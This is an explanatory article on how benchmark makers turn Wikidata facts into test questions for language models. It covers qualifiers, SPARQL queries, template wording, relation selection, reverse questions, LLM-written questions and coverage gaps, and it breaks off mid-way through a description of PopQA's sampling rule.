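# Question-answer benchmarks built from knowledge bases: coverage, answer quality and contamination

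## How a stored fact becomes a test question

A knowledge base stores facts about things and the relations between them in a form that a computer can search. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation has hosted alongside Wikipedia since 2012, is a large one that anyone may edit or copy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers, to test which facts a model has learned and how well it can work with them. Writing the questions by hand is slow. Many benchmark makers therefore insert facts from a knowledge base into question templates, each of which yields hundreds or thousands of questions.

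### What Wikidata stores

The basic unit of a knowledge base is the triple, a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Triples suit question writing because a question can be treated as a triple with its object missing. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) treat "What do Jamaican people speak?" as (Jamaica, language spoken, ?). The answer is whatever object the knowledge base holds in that place.

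The names in a triple stand for numbered entries. Wikidata gives every thing a number that begins with Q and every relation (or "property") a number that begins with P. Library Carpentry's lesson *What is Wikidata?* uses the example of the British Library, which is Q23308. Barack Obama is Q76, and "position held" is P39. Two people who share a name have different numbers. Each entry also has a label, a short description and a list of aliases, which are other names for the same thing. The label goes into the question. The aliases help with marking, since a model that answers "US senator" should get the point even if the label is "United States senator".

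A triple alone can omit details such as whether a fact is still true. Wikidata's definition of "position held", reprinted in *A Dataset for Hyper-Relational Extraction and a Cube-Filling Approach* (2022), covers any office that the subject "currently or formerly holds", so the triple doesn't show whether Obama is president or used to be. Editors can add such details with qualifiers, which are extra pairs of relation and value attached to a statement. In *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) write a qualified statement as (s, p, v)[q₁: v₁, …, qₙ: vₙ], where s is the subject, p the relation, v the object, and each q a qualifier with its own value. For example, the marriage of the actor George C. Scott is (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)[start time: 1960, end time: 1965]. In January 2025, about 332 million of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, roughly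 a fifth, had at least one qualifier. Benchmark makers mostly want three of them: start time (P580), end time (P582) and, for things that happen on one date, point in time (P585).

A subject can also have several statements with the same relation. Obama has two children, so Wikidata has two "child" statements for him, both correct. Other groups mix a current value with older or rival ones, and editors sort these by rank. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* lists three ranks: normal (the default), preferred, and deprecated, which is for values that stay on record although editors no longer stand by them. Many queries ask only for the "best-ranked" statements. The Wikimedia Phabricator task *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements* defines these as the highest-ranked statements in their group, excluding deprecated ones. If a group has a preferred statement, these queries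 therefore leave out all its normal ones.

### From query to finished question

Benchmark makers can get facts from Wikidata by writing a query in SPARQL, a language for searching stores of triples. A query is a pattern with blanks, each marked by a question mark in front of a name, as in ?author. SELECT introduces the blanks to return, and WHERE introduces the pattern. The result is a table with one row for each way the stored triples can fill the blanks.

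A query can return several rows for what looks like a single fact. Wikidata Query Service Tutorial's *Statements with Qualifiers* shows a query for the publication dates of nine Star Wars films that returns 32 rows, because each film came out on different dates in different countries. Each date has a qualifier giving the country. A benchmark maker who ignored the qualifiers would ask the same question about one film several times, each time with a different "correct" date.

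Barack Obama's time in the Senate can serve as an example from end to end. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) prints the statement from Wikidata: Barack Obama; position held; U.S. senator; start time 3 January 2005; end time 16 November 2008. This query asks for all of Obama's offices with their dates:

```
SELECT ?position ?start ?end WHERE {
  wd:Q76 p:P39 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P39 ?position ;
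             pq:P580 ?start ;
             pq:P582 ?end .
}
```

The second line starts at Obama and collects every "position held" statement. The lines below it take three things from each statement: the office, the start date and the end date. One row of the table therefore holds the Senate seat and its two dates. (The office comes back as a Q number, and an extra line fetches its English label.)

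Small choices in the query change the results. This version ignores rank, so it can return deprecated statements unless the maker adds a condition to exclude them. It also requires an end date, which is usually missing for an office that somebody still holds, so current office-holders are left out unless the maker marks that line as optional. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* takes a missing end date to mean that the statement still holds. A shorter query with the prefix wdt: skips the dates and, as State Library Victoria (2025) explains in a tutorial, returns only the preferred or "best" values.

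The next step is to fill in a template, a sentence with a slot for the subject. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) introduces the TempReason benchmark, whose template for P39 is "Which position did [subject] hold in [t]?" The slot [t] is filled with a random month between the start and end of the stored fact. If that month is June 2006, the question becomes "Which position did Barack Obama hold in June 2006?"

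The gold answer set, meaning the answers that count as correct, consists of every office whose dates cover June 2006. In this case the only such office is U.S. senator, along with its aliases if the benchmark's maker accepts them. The presidency is excluded because it began in 2009. If the question gives no date, the set grows. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark on how models deal with conflicting information, words its P39 question "What position does [subject] currently or formerly hold?", so both "senator" and "president" are correct. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced the PopQA benchmark, which counts as correct the object of any triple in the knowledge base that has the question's subject and relation.

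TempReason uses a Wikidata snapshot from 20 November 2022 instead of live queries. It rewrites each dated fact as a list of five items, (s, r, o, tₛ, tₑ), which stand for subject, relation, object, start and end. It then groups the facts by subject and relation, sorts each group by time, and keeps only groups with at least three facts, to produce questions whose answers change over time.

An award usually has one date, while an office has two. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* also prints Wikidata's entry for the writer Maya Angelou, which links her by "award received" to the Presidential Medal of Freedom, with 2010 as the point in time. *ConflictBank*'s template "Which award did [subject] receive?" would turn this into "Which award did Maya Angelou receive?" She won other awards, so a question writer who wants one answer has to add "in 2010" to the question and check that no other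 award has that date.

*UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) reprints a TempReason question about the "employer" relation: "Which employer did Lee Anna Clark work for after Southern Methodist University?" The gold answer is the University of Iowa. The question gives no date. Its template asks for the neighbour of a given employer in the sequence, so the answer depends on how the stored facts are ordered. The curriculum vitae of Clark (2022), a psychologist, supports the gold answer. It lists an associate professorship at Southern Methodist from 1990 to 1993 and a professorship at Iowa from 1993 to 2010. But it also lists a graduate-faculty post at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center from 1991 to 1995, which overlaps both. If the sequence included that post, the question would be harder to answer.

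### Four uses for the same question

In the closed-book setting, a model is given only the question and has to answer from memory. This tests which facts the model retained from training. In PopQA, an answer counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches a gold answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, among the strongest models of its day, answered 35% of the questions correctly.

A maker can instead supply a passage that contains the answer. TempReason supplies either the subject's Wikipedia page or a shuffled list of all the dated facts in the group. The list comes close to a pure test of reasoning about dates, because the model doesn't have to find the facts in running text. The passage for the Clark question mentions that she taught at Southern Methodist before her appointment at Iowa. When Uddin and colleagues gave GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, 150 of TempReason's dated questions, it got 40% right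 without a passage and 66% with one. On 150 before-and-after questions, it got 35% and 69%. A model given the passage may still answer from memory, so the higher scores don't measure reading alone.

In the search setting, the system has to find the passage itself. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built the benchmark EntityQuestions to test only this step, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They scored how often a search program placed a passage with the answer among its top 20 results. BM25, an older program that matches words, did this for 72.0% of questions. DPR, a neural network trained on question-and-answer pairs, did it for 49.7%, although it had clearly beaten BM25 on a well-known set of questions from real users. The template questions revealed a weakness with rare names that the older test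 had missed. Other researchers score the final answer. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, adding one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question raised the accuracy of GPT-3's davinci-003 version by 7 percentage points.

The last use requires statements instead of questions. Some researchers train detectors, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and predict whether the text is true. To train them, they need many true and false sentences with the same structure. *ConflictBank* pairs each of its question templates with a statement template, and a template such as "[subject] received the award [object]" can produce both kinds of sentence. Filling the slots with Maya Angelou and the Presidential Medal of Freedom makes a true sentence. Replacing the medal with the Nobel Prize in Literature, which she never won, makes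 the sentence false without changing its grammar or subject.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could recognise questions where a model names a former office-holder although it can also produce the current one. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To grade them, the researchers needed to know which office-holder was current, and they got this from the stored dates.

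### From human writers to automated pipelines

People still wrote the 108,442 questions in SimpleQuestions, a 2015 benchmark by Bordes and colleagues built on Freebase, a knowledge base that went offline in 2016. Annotators saw one fact at a time and wrote a question with the object as its answer, and they were told to vary their wording. The team had first removed every pair of subject and relation with more than ten objects, to avoid questions like "Name a person who is an actor?" The team also generated one question per fact automatically, but used these only to train its system. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which put machine-made items into the test itself. Its Wikidata part covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written template for each. The templates are fill-in-the-blank sentences because models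 of that time, such as Google's BERT, could predict a missing word but could not hold a conversation. Every answer had to be a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit, and the model ranked about 21,000 candidates for the blank. The larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average, with 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% for relations where both sides can have many partners. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of", it ranked "cardinal" above "pope", even though this sentence, like some others in LAMA, contains its answer.

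Later benchmarks replaced the blanks with full questions. EntityQuestions (2021) covers 24 relations, and PopQA (2022) has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, sorted by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. TempReason added dates in 2023. By 2026, Hossain and colleagues had automated nearly the whole process. A SPARQL query collects pairs of consecutive holders of the same post. A program checks that one term ends where the next begins, that the earlier holder served long enough to be mentioned in text, that the post had one holder at a time and no vacancy, and that each name has a proper English label. Templates turn the 8,746 surviving records into two questions each, one with a date and one without. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) instead starts from queries that real users sent to Wikidata. An AI agent repaired each query and wrote a matching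 question without templates, which produced 335,000 question-query pairs.

Templates produce many questions from little writing. Petroni and colleagues got 34,039 test items from 41 template sentences, whereas SimpleQuestions needed a person to write every question. Wikidata is free, and its licence allows any reuse. Makers can also set the difficulty in advance, because each question stays linked to a numbered entry. They can vary the popularity of the subject, which PopQA measures by page views. On its 4,000 questions about the least-read subjects, davinci-003 got only 19% right. They can also vary the date, and TempReason's test questions cover the years 998 to 2023.

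Anyone can also look up the answer. A Wikidata statement should cite at least one source, so a reader who doubts a gold answer can trace it to a particular statement and possibly to a source document. But benchmark makers can generate questions without checking the answers this way. Hossain and colleagues use "verified" to mean that a record passed their automatic checks. They do not claim that anyone checked the records by hand, and they released a sample of 200, with guidelines, for others to examine.

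## Choosing relations and wording the templates

Many relations in Wikidata make poor questions, so a benchmark maker has to pick suitable ones and write a sentence template for each. These choices matter more than they would in a hand-written test, because one unsuitable relation or ambiguous template spoils hundreds of questions.

### What makes a relation fit to ask about

Ideally, a subject has only one true object for the chosen relation, so that the question has a single right answer. A person has one date of birth but often has more than one child. The object should also stay the same over time. Otherwise, the right answer depends on when the benchmark's maker took the snapshot of the knowledge base and when the model's training data ended.

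The objects should have a single level of detail. Someone born in Honolulu was also born in Hawaii and in the United States, so "place of birth" has one object but several defensible answers. The objects should all be of one type, so that the same question word ("who", "where", "which award") suits every fact. Finally, one sentence has to be able to carry the relation's meaning for all its subjects. Offices, awards and employers each miss some of these marks:

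| Property | Position held | Award received | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object per subject | Fails: Obama was a senator, then president | Fails: Maya Angelou won several awards | Fails: Lee Anna Clark had posts at two institutions at once |
| Stable over time | Fails: terms of office end | Mostly holds, but people win further awards | Fails: people change jobs |
| One level of detail | Partly: "senator" or "senator for Illinois" | Partly: "Nobel Prize" or "Nobel Prize in Literature" | Fails: a university, its medical school or a department |
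| Objects of one type | Partly: elected offices, but also church ranks | Mostly holds: prizes, medals, orders | Partly: companies, universities, governments, private persons |
| One sentence carries the meaning | Fails: neither "holds" nor "held" suits every fact | Holds: "received" | Fails: "works for" is false of former staff |

Adding a date fixes most questions about offices, such as the one about Obama in June 2006. But the benchmark's maker then has to drop every office without stored dates. The date also makes the question harder, because a model may have learned that Obama was a senator without learning when he served. A date doesn't help with people who hold two offices at once, such as a minister who also sits in parliament.

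For an award, a benchmark maker can name the award in the question and ask for the year, as in "In which year did Maya Angelou receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom?" Years are easy to mark, but the question reveals that she won the medal, so it tests only whether the model remembers the date. The maker also has to leave out people who won the same award twice.

The employer relation is the hardest to repair. Adding a date to the question does not pick out one employer for Clark, whose posts overlapped from 1991. Asking for a person's "first employer" picks out one object if the stored jobs have start dates. But if the person's first job is missing from the knowledge base, the gold answer is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the stored data.

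### How benchmark makers select relations

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, explain their selection in unusual detail. BEAR is a benchmark for comparing how much different language models know, and it scores them by ranking a fixed list of possible answers. Its makers started from the 234 relations of KAMEL, a 2022 benchmark also built on Wikidata, and kept 78. Two of them judged the relations independently and then discussed their disagreements. They give four common reasons for dropping a relation:

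- It had too few objects with enough subjects each. BEAR uses every answer equally often within a relation, so that a model gains nothing by always picking the most common one.
- Its facts were likely to change. "Residence" went for this reason, since it would favour models whose training text came from the same period as the test.
- Wikidata often listed only some of the objects. Entries for "made from material" tend to name a few main components, so a model could lose a point for a correct answer.
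- Its subjects or objects were too varied for one template. "Country" links events, ships, roles, websites and technical standards to a country.

Some of the relations that Wiland and colleagues kept still had odd facts in them. The object of "head of government" is normally a named person, but in some cases Wikidata had a job title such as "president". The researchers had GPT-4 flag such outliers and decided case by case how to handle them. The larger version of the benchmark has 40,916 items. A smaller one, with 60 relations and 7,731 items, is quicker to run.

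The selection was not fully consistent. "Employer" was kept, although people change jobs at least as readily as they move house. Its template is in the present tense and produces "Mary Lou Williams works for Duke University", about a jazz pianist who died in 1981. Meta's model Llama 2 ranked Google first and Duke sixth, and the present tense may have contributed to that. Some items also have more than one correct answer among their options. Wiland and colleagues checked a random 100 items from the larger version by hand and found this in about 11%. For the Wikidata part of LAMA, the 2019 benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences, they found 35%, but there any word in BERT's vocabulary counted as an option.

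*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a study of whether models give vaguer answers when they don't know a fact, selects relations more strictly. It keeps 8 of 46 relations, all of them many-to-one, meaning that many subjects can share an object but each subject has only one. The paper relies on this to ensure a single right answer, but the label only describes how a relation usually behaves. For example, LAMA classifies "official language" as many-to-one, although Switzerland has four official languages.

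A relation can also suit some subjects and not others. For *PROOF*, a multiple-choice benchmark with 18,486 questions, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) therefore had an expert judge each relation separately for each class of subject. The expert marked 3,213 of 14,932 pairs of a class and a relation, about 22%, as relevant. A broad relation can thus stay in for the subjects it fits, and the benchmark covers 392 relations, compared with 78 in the larger BEAR. The weak point is that one person made all the relevance judgements, and nobody measured how often a second expert would have agreed.

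### Subjects that share a name

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hold facts that they fail to express, which required questions that were easy to mark. It kept only the EntityQuestions relations whose answers were hard to guess and unambiguous, with one answer per question. This left four of the 24 relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. Even a good relation can produce an unanswerable question if the subject's name is ambiguous.

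*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) largely followed these criteria. It excluded relations whose answers vary in level of detail, such as location, and relations whose answers a model can often guess from a name, such as country of citizenship. But Cheang and colleagues noticed that the criteria didn't cover subjects, so "record label" had passed even though many songs share a title. A question about the label of "Hello" could refer to Adele's song or Lionel Richie's. They therefore restricted their data to people and used four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Plain templates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", yielded 12,293 prompts.

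Restricting the subjects to people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One BEAR item reads "Ronaldo represents Brazil", because Wikidata's label for the Brazilian striker Ronaldo Luís Nazário de Lima is "Ronaldo". Llama 2 confused him with Cristiano Ronaldo and put 95% of its probability on Portugal. Both 2025 studies accepted a different weakness in the "spouse" relation, which is that people remarry. George C. Scott, whose marriage to Colleen Dewhurst was an example above, married several times.

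Ambiguous names are a bigger problem when the subject is obscure, because a reader or model has no obvious first guess about which one is meant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from the facts they can recall, reports an audit of 557 questions about little-known things in Wikidata. One question was "In what year was Putnam founded?" The stored entry was correct, but several places and organisations are called Putnam. A benchmark maker can identify the right one by adding a short description, such as "the publisher Putnam", but this also gives the model a clue that the bare name doesn't contain.

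### How wording changes the score

The wording of a template can greatly change a model's score on a single relation, but it matters much less for an average over dozens of relations. BEAR has three templates for each relation. For "capital of", Google's BERT got 63% right with "[X] is the capital of [Y]", 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop. Wiland and colleagues saw no such drop in the Llama 2 models, and they suspect that BERT, which learned mainly from Wikipedia, was trained on too few styles of writing. Across all 60 relations, the reported spread between templates was about one percentage point or less for most models.

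Comparing templates that ask for different facts can overstate the effect of wording. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested the three templates of Google-RE, a small part of LAMA drawn from Wikipedia. They counted how often the right answer was among a model's first ten guesses, averaged over 16 models. "[Subject] (born …)", which asks for a year of birth, scored 8.9, apparently in per cent. "[subject] was born in …", which asks for a place of birth, scored 0.0, and "[subject] died in …", which asks for a place of death, scored 0.03. They conclude that models struggle with some templates more than with others, but because each template asks for a different fact, the scores cannot separate the difficulty of the wording from the difficulty of the fact.

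Their comparison of templates with ordinary prose is more informative, because the facts stay the same. For LAMA's Wikidata facts, the models got 21% right on average when the blank was in a sentence from Wikipedia and 11% when it was in a template. For Google-RE the figures were 9.4% and 2.5%. (The larger BERT dropped the most, to 30% from either 72%, according to the paper's text, or 56%, according to its results table.) Unfamiliar wording may explain the drop, but so may the extra clues that a Wikipedia sentence often contains, for instance that the person is a Chinese singer-songwriter born in Shenzhen. Shaier and colleagues also found that models repeat the same few answers more often when the prompts share a template. The best general-purpose models stayed in roughly the same order, while weaker ones changed places.

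The largest collection of wordings is MyriadLAMA, from *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024), with 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations. One researcher wrote five templates per relation, GPT-4 paraphrased each of them 19 times, and human reviewers removed poor ones. The smaller BERT model got 0% of the facts right with the worst template for each relation and 35% with the best. Changing how the subject was named, for example from a full name to an alias, mattered less, and accuracy ranged from 7% to 14%.

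Newer models are also sensitive to wording. On MyriadLAMA, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 34% across all templates and 71% with the best template for each relation. The score was 88% if a fact counted as known whenever any wording produced the right answer, but some of that must be luck, since the benchmark has an average of 263 prompts for each subject-relation pair. Putting four solved examples with the same template before each question raised the average to 73%, about 5 points below the score for the best templates with examples included. Much of the difference between templates therefore came from some templates not making clear what kind of answer was expected.

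A template can suggest an answer by itself. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text such as "N/A". For the relation "instance of", a model then gave the word "science" a probability of 8% on average over all templates, but 53% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

Different wordings are only comparable if they mean the same thing, and Zhao and colleagues also checked this. One of them rated all 41 templates from a cleaned-up LAMA and 200 from each of three other datasets, without seeing which dataset each template came from. The other datasets included PARAREL, which contains paraphrases that people wrote, and LPAQA, which contains phrases that a program mined from text. A template could fail by being too narrow, like LAMA's "[X] plays [Y] music" for "genre", which leaves out film and literature. It could also fail by being too broad, like "[X]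 died in [Y]", which is meant for places but also fits years.

| Dataset | Source of the wording | Fluent | Covers every fact of the relation | Covers nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | People, one template per relation | 100% | 97.6% | 73.2% |
| PARAREL | People, paraphrasing | 99% | 90.5% | 79.0% |
| LPAQA | Mined from text | 57% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| MyriadLAMA | People, then GPT-4 | 100% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

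GPT-4's paraphrases read well, but they match the relation's meaning less often than paraphrases written by people. For example, "work location" in Wikidata means a place, but GPT-4 kept treating it as an employer, so the researchers added a warning to their instructions that the answer was not a company or organisation. The paraphrases they published still include "[X] once worked at [Y]", which most readers would complete with an employer.

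More templates let a benchmark's maker measure such effects. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) used ChatGPT to extend BEAR from three templates per relation to five, to estimate how consistently a model answers across paraphrases. The instructions around the question also affect scores. PROOF puts each question to 18 models with seven neutral versions of the instructions, keeping the question and its options the same. A request to be concise lowered the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen models by 26.5 percentage points and raised that of one of IBM's Granite models by 14.8. Scores from two benchmarks that share a template may therefore not be comparable if their instructions differ.

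### Asking the question in reverse

Every triple can in principle yield two questions, one asking for the object and one for the subject. Language models often do worse on the second kind. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B.

A fair reverse question needs a valid inverse relation as well as swapped names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the condition this way: if the fact is A R B, there must be an inverse relation R⁻¹ such that B R⁻¹ A follows. For example, "received" has the inverse "was awarded to". Even with a valid inverse, a relation that is suitable to ask about in one direction is often unsuitable in the other. "Who received the Presidential Medal of Freedom?" has hundreds of right answers, whereas "In which year did Maya Angelou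 receive it?" has one.

Tran and Takasu (2025), in *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, wrote a forward and a reverse template for each relation in a knowledge base of computer science papers. "Where does this author work?" becomes "Who works at this organization?" They tested a program that learns directly from the triples without reading the questions. Its first guess was right 56.2% of the time for the organisation and 22.1% for the author. The reverse question has many more candidate answers, since the knowledge base contains 8,680 authors and only 692 organisations. Part of the gap between the two directions can therefore arise even when no language model or question wording is involved.

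*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall. GPT-5 had a recall rate of 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a lower rate on reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The paper concludes that the models know the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

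PROOF doesn't fully support this. It tests 1,272 facts in both directions, always with multiple-choice questions, and 12 of its 18 models did reliably better on the forward questions. The differences were small, ranging from 7.2 points in favour of the forward direction to 6.9 points against it, and the strongest model did almost equally well in both. Chetvergov and colleagues tested open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the disagreement. Benchmark makers who mix directions should at least report the results for each direction separately.

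### Letting a language model write the question

Templates suit single facts. Questions that combine several facts soon become unreadable if a program strings templates together, so some makers now have a language model write each question. Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, describe such a procedure in full. They built questions for training and testing systems that search Wikidata, using a snapshot from February 2026. One of their examples starts from the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix:

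1. A program looks for conditions that single out the chosen answer in the snapshot. Here they are that the race took place at the Circuit de Monaco and was part of the 1986 Formula One championship.
2. A language model picks a named thing to hide, such as the Circuit de Monaco.
3. The program lists sets of one to three conditions that could stand in for the name. It keeps a set only if the race remains the sole match and if dropping any of the new conditions would let in another match. The model picks a set from this list, in this case "a street circuit" and "for auto racing".
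4. Model and program repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have made between three and ten replacements, counting the initial description as one. The Monaco question ends up with 16 links between things.
5. The procedure settles what to ask about the race. It can be its name, a year, a quantity or something about its participants. Here it is the number of laps.
6. A "writer" model receives the links, together with an invented person whose voice it should adopt, and turns them into a question.
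7. A program rejects any draft that contains an identifier, a hidden name or the answer.
8. A "critic" model compares the draft with the links. It checks that the question states every condition, asks for the right thing and reads naturally, and it can send the draft back once.

A model then rewrote the openings of 1,443 questions, and another model checked the changes. Of 2,003 sets of links, 1,498 became accepted questions. For 227 of these, the researchers waived objections to the wording but kept the checks on meaning.

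The finished Monaco question sounds like a person trying to remember something, but its meaning has drifted from the stored links. One clue is "a driver from the same motorsport discipline as Jos Verstappen". The stored discipline is endurance racing, because the driver, Nigel Mansell, took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans. The question doesn't mention this, and most people who know Verstappen will think of Formula One. The expected answer is Monaco's 78 laps, but a well-informed person could correctly give a different one, because the 1986 season also had races on street circuits in Detroit and Adelaide. The program found only one match, so the snapshot must lack some of the facts about those races.

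Chenene and colleagues say they have no human estimate of the meaning lost between links and question, so nobody knows how common such drift is. The same Gemini model wrote and checked the questions, so its checks may miss its own errors. A further 11,130 questions about single things were not checked by a critic. In tests, systems answered 31 to 46 of 50 single-thing questions correctly, depending on the model and its tools, but only 9 to 28 of 50 combined ones. Harder searching probably explains most of that difference, but unfaithful questions could explain some of it.

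Fixed templates give the maker exact control over wording. All questions about a relation differ only in the subject and, where there is one, the date, so phrasing cannot explain a difference in scores between popular and obscure subjects. One person can read all 41 LAMA templates in a few minutes and correct a bad one everywhere at once. But the language is stilted, as in *ConflictBank*'s "What position does [subject] currently or formerly hold?", and any mistake in a template affects every question made from it. A language model can choose the right tense for Mary Lou Williams and fit several conditions into readable prose, but its mistakes vary between questions, so somebody has to read each question to find them.

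PROOF combines the methods by having a Qwen model edit 20,266 candidate questions produced from templates. The model left 17,770 unchanged, rewrote 716 for fluency and rejected 1,780, for example because the template was malformed or the answer ambiguous. Only the rewritten questions, about 4% of the final set, can have changed in meaning at this stage. The rejections still affect which questions are in the test, and four of the 18 models that PROOF evaluates are also Qwen models.

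## Coverage: which facts the questions sample

Templates can only produce questions about facts that somebody has entered in the knowledge base. A psychologist may have had six employers while Wikidata lists two. Benchmark makers then use only some of the recorded facts, and may drop an employer because the entry has no start date. Both kinds of omission are more common for some people than for others, so they affect what a score means as well as how many questions there are.

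### What Wikidata leaves out

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) defines completeness as the proportion of real facts that a knowledge base covers. For most relations, nobody can calculate this because nobody has a full list of the real facts. Nearly all knowledge bases use the "open-world assumption", under which a fact they lack may still be true. Completeness is easy to check for a few relations. For example, everyone has a father, but in 2016 Wikidata listed one for only 2% of the people in it.

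Newer studies often count how many subjects have at least one value for a relation. Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026), in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, matched all 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021 to their Wikidata entries. Coverage differed greatly between relations:

| Relation | Speakers with at least one value |
|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 99.6% |
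| Place of birth | 99.5% |
| Position held | 97.9% |
| Award received | 39.9% |
| Educated at | 24.0% |
| Employer | 9.7% |
| Spouse | 6.1% |
| Father | 3.9% |

These percentages show how many entries have at least one value for a property, even if other values are missing. "Position held" looks almost complete because most of the speakers were members of parliament, and an entry that lists only that seat counts even if it omits three ministerial posts. The 60% without an award may include many people who never won one. The employer figure is a clearer sign of missing data, because most politicians presumably had a job before or alongside politics.

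The two measures can differ widely, as they do for languages. Over 99.9% of the speakers have at least one language in Wikidata, but English is listed for only about 1% of them, which Haider and colleagues attribute to incomplete recording. A benchmark built from these records would therefore mark many correct answers about the speakers' languages wrong, even though the relation seems complete.

Members of a national parliament are also unusually well documented. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) uses data on 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026. Only 38% had a recorded country of citizenship and 36% a recorded place of birth, compared with more than 99% of the Bundestag speakers.

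Some groups of people are also more likely to have an entry than others. About 53% of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data name a country in Western Europe or North America, where 14% of the world's people live. Women make up 28.7% of the people with a stated gender and 11.2% of the physicists. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on such gaps and distinguishes those that arise within Wikidata from those it takes over from its sources. It attributes the gender gap mainly to the sources. It attributes the gap between Western and non-Western artists to Wikidata itself, where Western artists typically have four times as many statements. The cause of a gap doesn't affect a benchmark's score, but it suggests whether another knowledge base would help. If the underlying books and newspapers contain little about a group, another knowledge base built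 from them will have the same gap.

Even people who have an entry may have very little information in it. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) compared the entries of 12,645 British and 1,822 Nigerian writers. They scored each entry on six features, such as references, links to other databases and the number of qualifiers per statement, and then used a program to group the entries into three clusters. The emptiest cluster, where the average score for qualifiers was zero, contained 80% of the Nigerian men and 66% of the Nigerian women, but only about a third of the British writers of either sex. The fullest cluster contained 24% of the British men, 15% of the British women and 1% of each Nigerian group. Country mattered more than gender, and among Nigerians the women had somewhat fuller entries than the men. The researchers suggest that editing campaigns for women's biographies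 may explain this, although their method can't separate the effect of editors from that of missing sources.

Neither Kronk nor Nwachukwu and colleagues count offices, awards and employers separately by country. The qualifier result still matters for all three relations, because many questions need the dates that qualifiers hold.

### What the filters remove

Benchmark makers then filter the facts that Wikidata does have. Most filters have a good practical reason, and most also favour well-documented subjects.

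**An English label.** Each template has a slot for a name, so Wiland and colleagues removed every subject and object without an English label from BEAR. Kronk found an English label for all 6.5 million people, but the query may have collected only people who had one, so it is hard to say how many people this filter removes. The same filter can be severe in other languages. In Kronk's data, 68% of people have a German label, 54% a Spanish one, 18% a Hindi one and 5% a Swahili one. A benchmark translated into Hindi would lose more than four fifths of its subjects. The remaining people would probably be internationally famous, so a model could score higher in Hindi than in English just because the questions were easier.

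Some benchmark makers require each subject to have a Wikipedia page, to make sure that the subject is real and that some text about it exists. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) combined this with other requirements when they built BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, from 10,000 random Wikipedia titles. Each article had to have at least 2,000 characters, and the matching Wikidata entry at least ten statements. A language model then rated each subject from 1 to 5 for how much factual content it offered, how unambiguous its name was and how suitable it was for testing. They removed any subject that scored below 3 on any of these ratings.

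Giordano and Razniewski designed BeQu to avoid what they call availability bias, the problem that a fixed set of questions can reveal only knowledge its makers thought to ask about. BeQu asks models for everything they know about a subject and checks their statements against Wikipedia and web pages. It therefore needs no list of relations, but its subjects still come from a heavily filtered list. The reference texts are also limited. In a sample of 100 subjects, the 20 web pages that BeQu collects for each subject contained about 41% of the information in 200 pages.

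Wiland and colleagues went beyond requiring one Wikipedia article and favored subjects with articles in several languages. This removes subjects of mainly local interest, such as a mayor who has an article only in Polish.

**A minimum number of page views.** This filter removes obscure subjects directly. It also ties the benchmark to the months in which somebody counted the views, because a politician who draws many readers during a scandal may draw few a year later. PopQA has no fixed minimum, but its sampling rule has a similar effect. For each triple its makers drew a random number R between 0 and 1 and kept the triple only if

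```
f > exp(8R − 6)
```

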